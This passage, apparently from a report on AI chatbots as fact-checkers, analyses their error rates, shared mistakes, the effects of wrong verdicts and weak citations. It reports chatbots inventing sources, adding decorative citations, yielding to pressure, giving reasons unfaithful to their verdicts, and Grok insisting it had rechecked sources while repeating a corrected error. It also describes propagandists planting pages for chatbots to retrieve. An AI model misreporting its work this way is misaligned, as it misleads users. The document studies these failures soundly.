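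The results were better than those of the trial. The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. The most common weaknesses were giving an old figure or policy as the current one and giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The second could matter a lot to someone in Wales or Scotland trying to find out what they are entitled to. The chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate, and these were mostly about settled public information, so we can't infer from them how the same chatbots would do with a viral video.

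Pressure can change an answer too. Pavlíček and colleagues review experiments in which language models went along with answers they were shown, small models most readily. They also cite work in which models told to review their own answers, with no new information, tended to make them worse, turning right answers into wrong ones at least as often as the reverse. An early version of their own tribunal also yielded to pressure. A user who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" puts it in much the same position, because the question contains no evidence. The user therefore learns very little about the claim if the verdict changes.

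## How a small error rate can do large harm

In most of these tests, the models' errors were not rare. But models are improving, and Quelle and Bovet claimed that a checker could have devastating effects even if it were wrong only "infrequently". Whether that is true depends partly on how many people ask for verdicts, what they ask about, and what they do with a wrong answer.

### How many wrong verdicts

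The expected number of wrong verdicts is the number of requests multiplied by the error rate. For the 1,555,275 requests that Renault and colleagues counted on X in 2025, an error rate of 1% would mean about 15,600 wrong verdicts, and a rate of 5% about 77,800. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate. Under some crude assumptions, Grok's agreement with professional fact-checkers implies a rate of 32%, which would mean about 498,000 wrong verdicts.

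Wack and Warren's 10% random sample of replies asking Grok whether something was true contains 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, which implies about 479,000 over the two months. Usage rises when mistakes are most likely. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, reports that mentions of Grok rose from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. An average error rate from quieter weeks would understate the number of errors on a day like that.

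Most of these answers have a tiny audience, however. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025. X displayed the median reply 44 times, and it received no likes, replies or reposts. A typical wrong verdict on X therefore probably misleads very few people beyond the one who asked for it, although a few widely seen replies could account for most of the total audience.

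A higher volume of verdicts means more right ones as well as more wrong ones. At an error rate of 1%, X users would have received about 15,600 wrong verdicts and about 1.54 million right ones. A large number of errors is therefore not enough to conclude that people would be better off without the checker.

### How far to trust a "false" verdict

A checker can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong in half the cases where it calls a claim false. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are false, and gives the right verdict on 95% of the false claims and 95% of the true ones. It correctly labels 475 false claims as false, but it also labels 475 of the 9,500 true claims as false.

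In general, if π is the base rate (the share of claims that are false), *s* is the share of false claims that the checker labels false, and *t* is the share of true claims that it labels true, then

share of "false" verdicts that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − t)).

The table works this out for 10,000 claims at three base rates, with *s* and *t* both at 95%.

| Claims that are false | Correct "false" verdicts | Mistaken "false" verdicts | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
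|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 95% |
| 92% | 8,740 | 40 | 99.5% | 62% |

The middle row is closest to the posts that people question on X, about half of which seem to be accurate. The last row is roughly the mix that professional fact-checkers publish, if we count every verdict other than "true" as false. In that row the problem is reversed, and more than a third of the "true" verdicts are mistaken.

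A base rate as low as 5% is more likely when a platform checks every post than when it checks only those someone has doubted. This matters because Quelle and Bovet recommend language models for content moderation. In their two-label test, GPT-4 with search agreed with PolitiFact on about 79% of the statements on the false side and 78% of those on the true side. If we treat those as accuracy rates and assume that 5% of claims are false, then out of 10,000 claims GPT-4 would correctly label 393 as false and wrongly label about 2,120 true ones as false. Only about 16% of its "false" verdicts would be right, so a platform that hid posts based on them would mostly hide true ones. Newer models are better, and ordinary posts are probably easier to judge than the statements PolitiFact selects, so these figures don't predict how a current system would perform.

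### The same mistake for everyone

When many people consult the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask about one post and the error rate is 5%. If errors were independent, about 50 people would get a wrong answer, and they would have a good chance of hearing the right one from somebody else. If the model gave everyone the same answer, there would be a 5% chance that everyone would get a wrong answer and a 95% chance that nobody would. The expected number of wrong answers is 50 in both cases, but when the error is shared, nobody in the group has the right answer to correct the others.

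Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. DFRLab followed one AI-generated video from June 2025, which supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins and had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Of the replies posted before a correction appeared under the post, 31% confirmed that the video showed damage at the airport. Grok sometimes confirmed the destruction and denied it within the same minute, so what a user learned depended partly on chance. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and reported text in the video that wasn't there.

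The correction was a Community Note. X users write these notes on posts, and X displays one only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Grok began citing the note within a minute of its earliest known appearance and cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, although some replies still treated the video as real. When a correction exists, it can therefore improve many answers.

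Reliable information about a post often doesn't exist yet when users call on Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that, among the posts in their sample that eventually received a displayed note, users had called on Grok before the note appeared in 85.7% of cases. The median displayed note arrived 21 hours after the post, while Grok's median response time was under three minutes. Glauser (2026) interviewed Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University for *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* Martel considers AI very helpful against well-debunked conspiracy theories and myths, but says language models have no existing body of information to draw on for unfolding events. A search engine helps only after somebody has published reliable information.

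A chatbot may repeat an error even after users have corrected it. During the war with Iran, a genuine video showed rows of fire burning in drainage canals beside a Tehran street. RTÉ reports that Grok attributed it to a 2017 wildfire in California. Users challenged the answer, supplied footage of the California fire for comparison and added notes to Grok's reply. X's head of product told the chatbot to revise its answer in light of the Community Note. Grok said it had checked its sources again and repeated that the video was from California.

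A reader who checks a chatbot's answer with another company's chatbot may well get the same mistake. In 12 of the 33 entries that Full Fact recorded before publication, chatbots from at least two companies made the same mistake. For instance, three Gemini models and ChatGPT all mistook footage of a march in September 2025 for footage of one in May 2026. We can't tell from these entries how often errors coincide, because Full Fact listed only the mistakes. In many cases the shared wrong answer was the false claim already circulating online, which is the claim a reader most needs the checker to judge correctly.

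### What wrong verdicts do to beliefs

A wrong verdict does little harm if nobody believes it. The most detailed experiment on this is *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). DeVerna also led the later test on PolitiFact's archive, which is a separate study. The researchers recruited 2,159 Americans, matched to the population by gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real headlines about American politics, split evenly between true and false and between those favouring each party. Some participants were asked whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it.

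A control group saw only the headlines. Another group also saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, a third could reveal the assessment by clicking a button, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person. The assessments came from the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023, which had no web search. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

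DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones that they believe. ChatGPT's assessments had no significant effect on it, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who had to see the assessments than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9. It was almost unchanged among people who could choose whether to see them. The results for sharing were similar. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing, mainly by making people more willing to believe and share true headlines.

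This result is weaker evidence for human over machine fact-checking than it appears. One of the researchers wrote the human fact-checks knowing the right answers, and each began by stating plainly that the claim was true or false. ChatGPT got 21 of the 40 headlines right. The experiment therefore compares fact-checks that were always right and clear with ones that were right about half the time and often unsure. The researchers also added the human fact-check group in 2024, at the request of reviewers, a year after collecting the rest of the data, so they did not randomly assign participants between that group and the control group.

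The effects appear when we separate the headlines by ChatGPT's verdict. The table shows the significant differences, in percentage points, between people who had to see the assessments and the control group.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | – | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | – | – |
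| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | – |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False, called false | 18 | – | – |

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, about 13 fewer people in every 100 believed the headline. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, about nine more people in every 100 believed it, so abstaining is not always safe. Some readers may take an answer such as "it is possible, but I have no information on whether this happened" as mild support.

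DeVerna and colleagues had not registered a prediction for this breakdown and describe it as exploratory. The result on unsure verdicts comes from only two headlines, so something peculiar about either could explain it, and I would give it very little weight. The result on true headlines called false comes from four headlines and is statistically much stronger, so I would give it considerable weight.

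ChatGPT's correct verdicts on false headlines did not significantly reduce belief in them, so in this experiment its errors changed people's beliefs more than its correct verdicts did. This may have more to do with the headlines than with ChatGPT. Human fact-checks barely reduced belief in the false headlines either, perhaps because most people already doubted them.

People who chose to open ChatGPT's assessment were 29 points more likely to believe headlines that it had correctly called false than people who left it closed. The assessments did not necessarily cause the belief, because participants decided which ones to open and may have opened them mostly for headlines they already found plausible. The comparison still suggests that some people read a correct verdict and ignored it.

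Results were more encouraging in Renault and colleagues' later experiment, where verdicts from Grok and Perplexity improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks usually do. The two findings are compatible because people seem to move towards what a chatbot tells them, at least some of the time. Whether their beliefs become more accurate therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right and which claims it gets wrong.

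An error can harm someone other than the person who asked the question. In August 2025, the news agency AFP published a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. RTÉ reports that Grok told users the picture showed a child in Yemen in 2018. Grok's original reply may have had a small audience, but users spread the answer widely, and people publicly accused a French lawmaker of disinformation for sharing the genuine photograph.

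### Wrong answers about voting

Questions about how to vote have clear answers, and a wrong one can keep someone from voting. In 2024, PBS reported on tests in which four out of five chatbots gave the false answer that people in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before Election Day. Nevada had allowed registration on Election Day since 2019. A person who believed the false answer might have stayed at home. This is another mistake that models from several companies shared.

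AI Democracy Projects (2024), which ran those tests, also worried about smaller mistakes. It describes a "steady erosion of the truth" through hundreds of partly correct, partly misleading answers, and suggests that voters could give up because everything seems too complicated and contradictory. That is plausible, but a test of chatbots' answers cannot confirm a prediction about how voters would react.

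Newer systems still make these errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results from a study of seven AI products, which the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers asked the products popular questions, worded exactly as they appeared in Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

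In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. An old address for an election office's website is an error, but a much less damaging one than a wrong deadline. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That category is broader, since an incomplete answer may contain nothing false.

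Products also varied widely around the average. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were incorrect or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The products gave no usable answer (a refusal, an error or a blank) to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. These responses don't count as wrong answers, but they leave Spanish-speaking voters with less help.

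Gardner argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts right should not provide them. Whether voters would be better off without these systems depends on where they would get their information instead.

### What people would do without a chatbot

Without automated checks, many claims would not be checked at all. Professional fact-checkers cannot review most of what circulates, and Community Notes appear on only a small fraction of the posts that people ask Grok about. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to consider the alternative to AI tools, because few voters will spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over an AI tool, but that the tools have since become more accurate. He would still prefer them to draw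 on a curated and verified database.

Chatbots compare well with ordinary search in at least one test. Huo reports that they correctly debunked false narratives from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, remarked that a teacher whose students did as well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". But that test used documented falsehoods. For fast-moving news and pictures of a conflict, Indicator advises against trusting Grok's answer to a single question, though it allows that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale.

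Shared answers could be good for public debate. If millions of people ask the same few models to check claims, and the models are usually right, people who disagree about politics might at least agree on more of the facts. Grok, for example, repeated one correction about the airport video to dozens of people. But this depends on people using the same models, and Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Since the two bots gave the same verdict on only about half the posts that both rated, supporters of the two parties could end up with different beliefs about the facts.

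A chatbot may also weaken the alternatives to it. Glauser reports that Renault and colleagues noticed a substantial fall in submissions to Community Notes when X launched the Grok bot in March 2025, though other things may have caused the fall. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a displayed note, but that result compares individual posts and can't rule out an overall decline. If users did stop writing notes because Grok was available, the loss would be considerable, because the two bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

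### When checking pays

A simple model brings these considerations together. Let *b* be the benefit of a right verdict, *h* the harm of a wrong verdict that the reader believes, *e* the error rate, and *c* the share of wrong verdicts that readers catch. A right verdict occurs with probability 1 − *e*, and a wrong one that nobody catches with probability *e*(1 − *c*). The checker does more good than harm if

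(1 − e)b > e(1 − c)h,

which we can rearrange as

e < b / (b + (1 − c)h).

Suppose a wrong verdict does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. If readers catch no errors, automated fact-checking does more good than harm only while the error rate is below 1/11, or 9.1%. If readers catch half the errors, the limit rises to 1/6, or 16.7%. The table gives the highest tolerable error rate for other values.

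| Harm of a wrong verdict | Readers catch none | Readers catch half | Readers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit of a right one | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10 times the benefit | 9.1% | 16.7% | 50% |
| 100 times the benefit | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.1% |

This gives a precise version of Quelle and Bovet's premise. Even rare errors make a checker harmful on balance if a wrong verdict does enough harm relative to the good a right one does. The table also shows why they ask for verdicts that people can verify. When *h* is much larger than *b*, a checker whose readers catch half its errors can be wrong nearly twice as often before it does more harm than good.

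We can also use the formula to find how harmful errors would have to be before a checker stopped being worth using. For voting logistics, with 13.9% of answers wrong and no reader catching the errors, the limit is 6.2 times the benefit of a right answer. It would be nine times if one answer in ten were wrong, and twice if one in three were. If only the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter are harmful, and the other wrong answers are merely useless, the limit rises from 6.2 to about 14.6 times. The harm may exceed even that for a voter who could have found the right deadline in a minute on an official website, because that voter gains little from a chatbot's correct answer and could lose their vote through a wrong one.

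That example exposes an assumption in the formula, which compares the checker with nothing. If the reader would otherwise have got some benefit *a* from a search or an official website, the checker has to do better than that, and the condition becomes

e < (b − a) / (b + (1 − c)h).

If *h* is ten times *b*, no errors are caught, and the alternative is half as good as a right verdict, the limit drops from 9.1% to 4.5%. The case for using a chatbot therefore depends on the alternative, which Velez asks about. It is stronger for a rumour that nobody else will check than for a question that a government website answers well.

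The formula leaves out the reader's time and assumes that people who check never reject a right verdict by mistake. It also treats harm as proportional to the number of people misled. A shared error could make that assumption false, since giving the wrong date to a thousand voters in one close district may do more harm than giving it to a thousand scattered across the country.

Abstaining when a verdict is likely to be wrong can prevent more harm than the benefit it gives up. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen model abstained more often than the smaller one and gave 35 fewer right verdicts and 22 fewer wrong ones. If readers catch no errors and an abstention does neither good nor harm, the larger model is the better choice once a wrong verdict does about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. DeVerna and colleagues' result on unsure verdicts is a weak reason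 to doubt that abstentions are entirely harmless.

Nobody has measured *b* or *h* for any of these systems. The harm of a wrong verdict depends on how far it changes what people believe and on what they then do, but experiments show only the first. The harm also varies so much between claims that an average would be of little use. Even the error rate is uncertain wherever the only evidence is agreement with fact-checkers, who may be wrong themselves. As for *c*, researchers can count how often readers open a source, but nobody knows what share of wrong verdicts readers catch in everyday use. A reader can open a source and still miss the error, particularly if the source doesn't contain what the chatbot cited it for.

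## What a cited source shows about a verdict

Readers can check a verdict against its source only if the answer names one, and most of Grok's answers on X don't. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of the answers gave a link or named a specific source, 59.8% mentioned only unnamed "reports" or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence.

Even the 30.4% is generous, because an answer could qualify by naming a news agency without giving a link, headline or date. The split is also approximate, because a small Claude model sorted the answers, and the two people who reviewed 100 of them checked how it had read the verdicts, not the sources. Wack and Warren also don't report whether answers with a named source were right more often.

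They started with a sample of 47,899 requests and excluded those about posts that had disappeared or were replies. That left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of the requests. In nine in ten of these, the dispute was over a stated fact rather than a quotation or a picture. A written source is the natural evidence for most such facts.

Missing sources matter more on X because readers usually have no other fact-check to consult. Community Notes include source links, but 84.4% of the posts in the sample received no note, and X was displaying a note on only 3.3%, or about one post for every thirty answers from Grok. Coverage was slightly better for popular posts, since the posts with displayed notes had 5.3% of all the likes. As in Bobek and colleagues' sample, displayed notes usually appeared only after somebody had asked Grok, and the median delay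 here was 7.3 hours.

People who doubt a true post get the least help. Grok judged about half of the posts with a clear verdict to be true, and 89.6% of the posts it judged true received no note. X lets contributors write notes that call a post accurate but never displays them under the post. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these notes on the posts in the sample, and 60.6% of the ratings on them were "Helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. For someone who doubts an accurate post, Grok's "true" may be the only confirmation on the page, and it probably comes without a source.

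### Six questions about a citation

When an answer cites a source, there are six things to check: whether the source exists, whether it opens, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is reliable, whether it is independent of the other sources, and whether the answer leaves out evidence on the other side.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC, documents failures of all six kinds. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The assistants were answering ordinary news questions rather than checking submitted claims, but citations can fail in the same ways in both tasks.

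ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced believable links to pages that did not exist. Some of the links pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed articles without explanation. Older models that were asked to supply sources themselves invented them far more often. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, asked three models for headlines from ten well-known news outlets that would prove or disprove a political statement. Of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 headlines, 3,990 resembled nothing in the results of a news search. Each search returned only ten articles, so the searches may have missed some real ones, but they are very unlikely to have missed thousands.

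Readers may be unable to check a source even when it exists. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A paywalled article may be an excellent source, but readers without a subscription have to trust the chatbot's account of it.

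The most basic way a citation can fail is that the cited page doesn't contain the claim. A Perplexity answer cited a page from Tagesschau, a German news programme, for the claim that Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page does not describe it that way. Another answer, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, quoted words that appear nowhere in the BBC articles it cited. In a subtler case, Perplexity found nothing about Musk's salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. The site had not covered the subject, so it was not evidence for or against the claim.

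A cited page can fully support a sentence and still be unreliable. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz, which the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. An outlet's good reputation is not always enough either. Gemini's answer about the salute also drew on a Radio France comedy segment, including a lewd joke, as though it were reporting.

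Three sources that depend on one another provide little more evidence than one. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited the Kremlin twice and the Russian embassy in Ireland once, so all three sources belonged to the Russian government. If each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand when their errors are unrelated, but one in ten when two of them copied the third, and the reader sees three links in both cases.

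An answer can pass all of these tests and still mislead by omission. Copilot presented the White House's account of how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Opening the cited pages will rarely reveal the omission, since a page that supports one side may not mention the other. The reader has to search for the missing evidence, which is much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

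### How often the broadcasters found problems

The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers and with accuracy in 20%. The sourcing figure includes answers with no direct links and answers whose sources didn't support them. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average for the other three assistants was about 18%.

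Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. It often attributed information to a broadcaster while linking to another source or to nothing. The journalists' questions may have encouraged this, because each began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in how it worded its answers. People don't normally ask questions that way, so the 72% could overstate how often users would meet the problem.

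The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% to 51% between broadcasters, and some of that variation may come from how strictly their journalists judged. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. But the examples are specific enough that anyone with the answer and the cited page could verify them.

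The assistants were improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in its earlier study, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 2025 figures the following summer. Those figures describe products that are now well over a year old. Full Fact's ten-week test is more recent and also found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

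### Citation precision and recall

Rating whole answers for "significant" problems involves a lot of judgment. Two narrower measures count how well the citations support the text. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, wholly or in part. Citation recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support:

precision = supporting citations / all citations

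recall = fully supported sentences / all factual sentences

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town council closed the library to pay for a car park. The chatbot answers "true" and adds four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Citation | What the cited page contains | Support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the library in March. | A | A newspaper report of the closure in March | Yes |
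| | B | The library's opening hours in 2019 | No |
| The library had 40,000 visitors the year before. | C | An annual report that gives 14,000 | No |
| The council approved a new car park in May. | D | The minutes of the council's vote in May | Yes |
| | E | A newspaper report of the vote | Yes |
| The savings from the library paid for the car park. | None | – | No |

Three of the five citations (A, D and E) support their sentences, so precision is 60%. Two of the four sentences (the first and third) have full support, so recall is 50%.

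The worst problem is that the sentence on which the verdict depends has no source, and neither number reflects this. The library closed and the car park went ahead, but nothing in the answer connects the two. If the chatbot dropped the sentence about visitors, along with citations B and C, precision would rise to 100% and recall to 67%, but the verdict would be no better supported. A more useful score would give extra weight to the sentences that would change the verdict if they were false, though somebody would have to decide which those are.

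Both measures also test only whether the cited sources support the answer. An answer could score 100% on each while citing only propaganda, or while leaving out a newspaper report that a government grant paid for the car park.

### Four assistants and 100 false claims

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, examined both whether the sources chat assistants cite are reliable and whether they support the assistants' answers, on a much larger scale than journalists could manage by hand. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. They reworded the claims so that a search would be less likely to return the original fact-check.

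The researchers put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat using six prompts. Three were written as if by a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and three as if by a believer who wanted to confirm it. That made 600 conversations per assistant, all in English and through the public websites, with web search switched on.

To judge reliability, they mainly used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and left unrated sites out of the percentages. To judge support, they used a program that broke each answer into small factual statements and picked the five passages most relevant to each statement from the pages the assistant had cited. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then classified each statement as supported or not by those passages.

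| Assistant | Citations | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing disinformation | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8,416 | 75% | 2.3% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 12,103 | 71% | 2.0% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 3,592 | 86% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 4,587 | 80% | 1.1% | 4% | 74% |

The percentages for credible and non-credible sources don't add up to 100 because some sources, such as social media, fall in between.

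Few of the cited sources were outright bad, but a longer list of sources, though it may look more thorough, is more likely to include a bad one. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited about six, and a much smaller share of its conversations included such a site.

A more common problem was lack of support in the cited pages, which affected between 14% and 26% of the statements. If an answer makes ten factual statements, each with an independent 85% chance of being supported, all ten will be supported only about one time in five. In practice, unsupported statements probably cluster in the worse answers, so the share of fully supported answers should be higher. Still, a reader who finds one citation sound has learned little about the others.

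The support figures could be too low or too high. A well-supported statement would count as unsupported if the supporting passage was not among the five that the program picked out. But a statement with no citation of its own could count as supported if any page cited in the conversation backed it up, so the measure is more lenient than citation recall. Nobody checked the model's judgments by hand in this study, though Vykopal and colleagues chose the model because an earlier version had agreed well with human judges elsewhere.

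They also scored how many statements had support from credible sources. Qwen Chat's answers on health scored 81% for support from credible sources but 77% for support from any source. That would be impossible if both were shares of the same statements, so the two scores must have different denominators. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show how many statements rested on weak sources.

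The imaginary user's beliefs made little difference to the share of non-credible sources. GPT-4o's share was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, with overlapping margins of error, and Perplexity's was slightly lower for the believer. The subject mattered more. The share was highest on climate change and the war in Ukraine, and support from credible sources was weakest on local claims.

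One result suggests that more computation could help. GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. But because GPT-5's own switching determined which conversations used this mode, they may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison can't show that thinking caused the difference.

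The test was easy in one important respect, because fact-checkers had already dealt with every claim and there was usually something good to cite. Both OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site in 89% of conversations, Perplexity in 80% and Qwen Chat in 63%. Vykopal and colleagues also scored sources and statements but not verdicts, so their results don't show whether better citations went with better verdicts.

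### False pages written for chatbots to find

A wrong verdict can have real, working citations that support every sentence, because somebody wrote the cited pages to spread the false claim. A propagandist may be able to influence a chatbot's answers just by publishing a false story on many websites and letting search engines index it. If someone then asks about the story and the search returns those pages, the model may summarise them accurately, and its citation precision and recall could both be perfect.

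Publishing false pages should work best on subjects that reliable outlets have barely covered, such as a very recent event or an invented scandal about a minor official. On a well-covered subject, the false pages have to compete with many good ones. Five links to copies of one fabricated story on different domains can also pass for independent confirmation, though they provide no more evidence than a single copy.

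Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 disinformation sources in the answers about the war in Ukraine. Roughly three-quarters of these sources had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. Their paper cites earlier research reporting that Russian propaganda had already entered Western AI systems. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) shows that the concern persists, citing the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

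A chatbot may cite a propaganda site to show where a false claim began, so the share of statements supported by non-credible sources is more informative than the number of links. On the war in Ukraine, that share was 3.2% for GPT-4o, 1.6% for GPT-5, 0.3% for Perplexity and 0.2% for Qwen Chat. These averages are small, but individual answers can be much worse. When Qwen Chat did cite a non-credible source, such sources supported around 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

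Chatbots also reject a good deal of propaganda, at least when others have already documented it, as in NPR and NewsGuard's test. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes one of the test's 30 questions. Russia had shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv that June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot identified the premise as false.

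A reader is unlikely to recognise a planted page by checking whether it supports the answer, because a planted page will support it. In a similar case from Full Fact's earlier trial on fresh claims, a Gemini model cited fake news articles for a false story about King Charles, and the articles did contain the story. The reader would have had to ask who published them and whether anyone else had reported it.

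### What a citation requirement would catch

A rule that every verdict must come with a source would exclude the answer about the payment to Iran in Quelle and Bovet's experiment, which named no source. It would also exclude about 70% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample, and more if naming an outlet without a link didn't count. The greatest benefit might be that a system that finds nothing to cite would have to abstain, if its developer allows that, instead of giving a verdict from stored knowledge or from the wording of the claim.

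A developer could meet a requirement to cite sources by adding links to whatever the model was going to answer anyway. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the references it saw as "ceremonial citations", there to create an impression of research. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages and used three. The other six included articles about first-class train seats and a 2012 outbreak of mumps, which would still earn credit under a rule that only counted links.

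Requiring the sources to support the text would be much stricter, and software can do part of that checking. This requirement would catch the Tagesschau claim and the invented quotations about the strike, but not the disinformation site, the three Russian government pages or the one-sided account of the tariffs, because in each of those cases the sources could support everything in the answer.

Some checks on a cited source take much more work than others. A program can quickly test whether a link works, and comparing a sentence with the cited page takes a short read. Judging an outlet requires knowledge of its record, and establishing that two reports are independent requires tracing the origin of the information in each. Someone has to investigate the claim again to find out whether the answer omitted something important.

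Some correct verdicts are also hard to cite. If a rumour is baseless, there may be no page that denies it, and the best evidence is that a thorough search found nothing. The Gemini model was in this position when it correctly reported no sign of a dispute between Prince William and the mayor of London. A strict citation requirement could lead a system to abstain on such claims, or to cite a page that doesn't mention the subject as if it denied the claim, as Perplexity did with the Georgian site. It would be more honest for the system to report which searches it ran and that they found nothing.

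A record of the searches would also have helped with the beer verdict, because readers could not tell from its four sources that the model never looked up Anheuser-Busch. That information is part of the account of how the system reached its verdict, and it is useful only if the account is true.

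## Whether the stated reasoning explains the verdict

A reader may want to know whether the reasons given for a verdict are sound, meaning that they are true and support the verdict. The reader may also want to know whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the system reached the verdict.

A model can give a sound argument for a verdict that isn't its actual reason for reaching it, as the claim about the "ransom" payment to Iran illustrates. Suppose a model rates the claim Mostly False because it learned PolitiFact's rating in training, but justifies the verdict by explaining that the United States already owed Iran the money and citing the article in *Time*. The argument is sound but the justification is unfaithful, because the model would have given the same rating if *Time* had never published the article. Suppose another model rates the claim Half True because people dispute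 the word "ransom", and gives that as its reason. This justification is faithful, but the argument is poor, since a dispute doesn't show that both sides have equally good evidence. Quelle and Bovet's system gave much the same reason for its "half-true", and nobody can tell from the text alone whether that was the real reason.

Soundness is enough for a reader who only wants to know about this one claim, but faithfulness matters more to a reader deciding whether to rely on the system again. The good argument about Iran from the model that recalled PolitiFact's rating is weak evidence of how well that model will judge a new claim, because there will be no rating to recall.

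### Scores that require the right evidence

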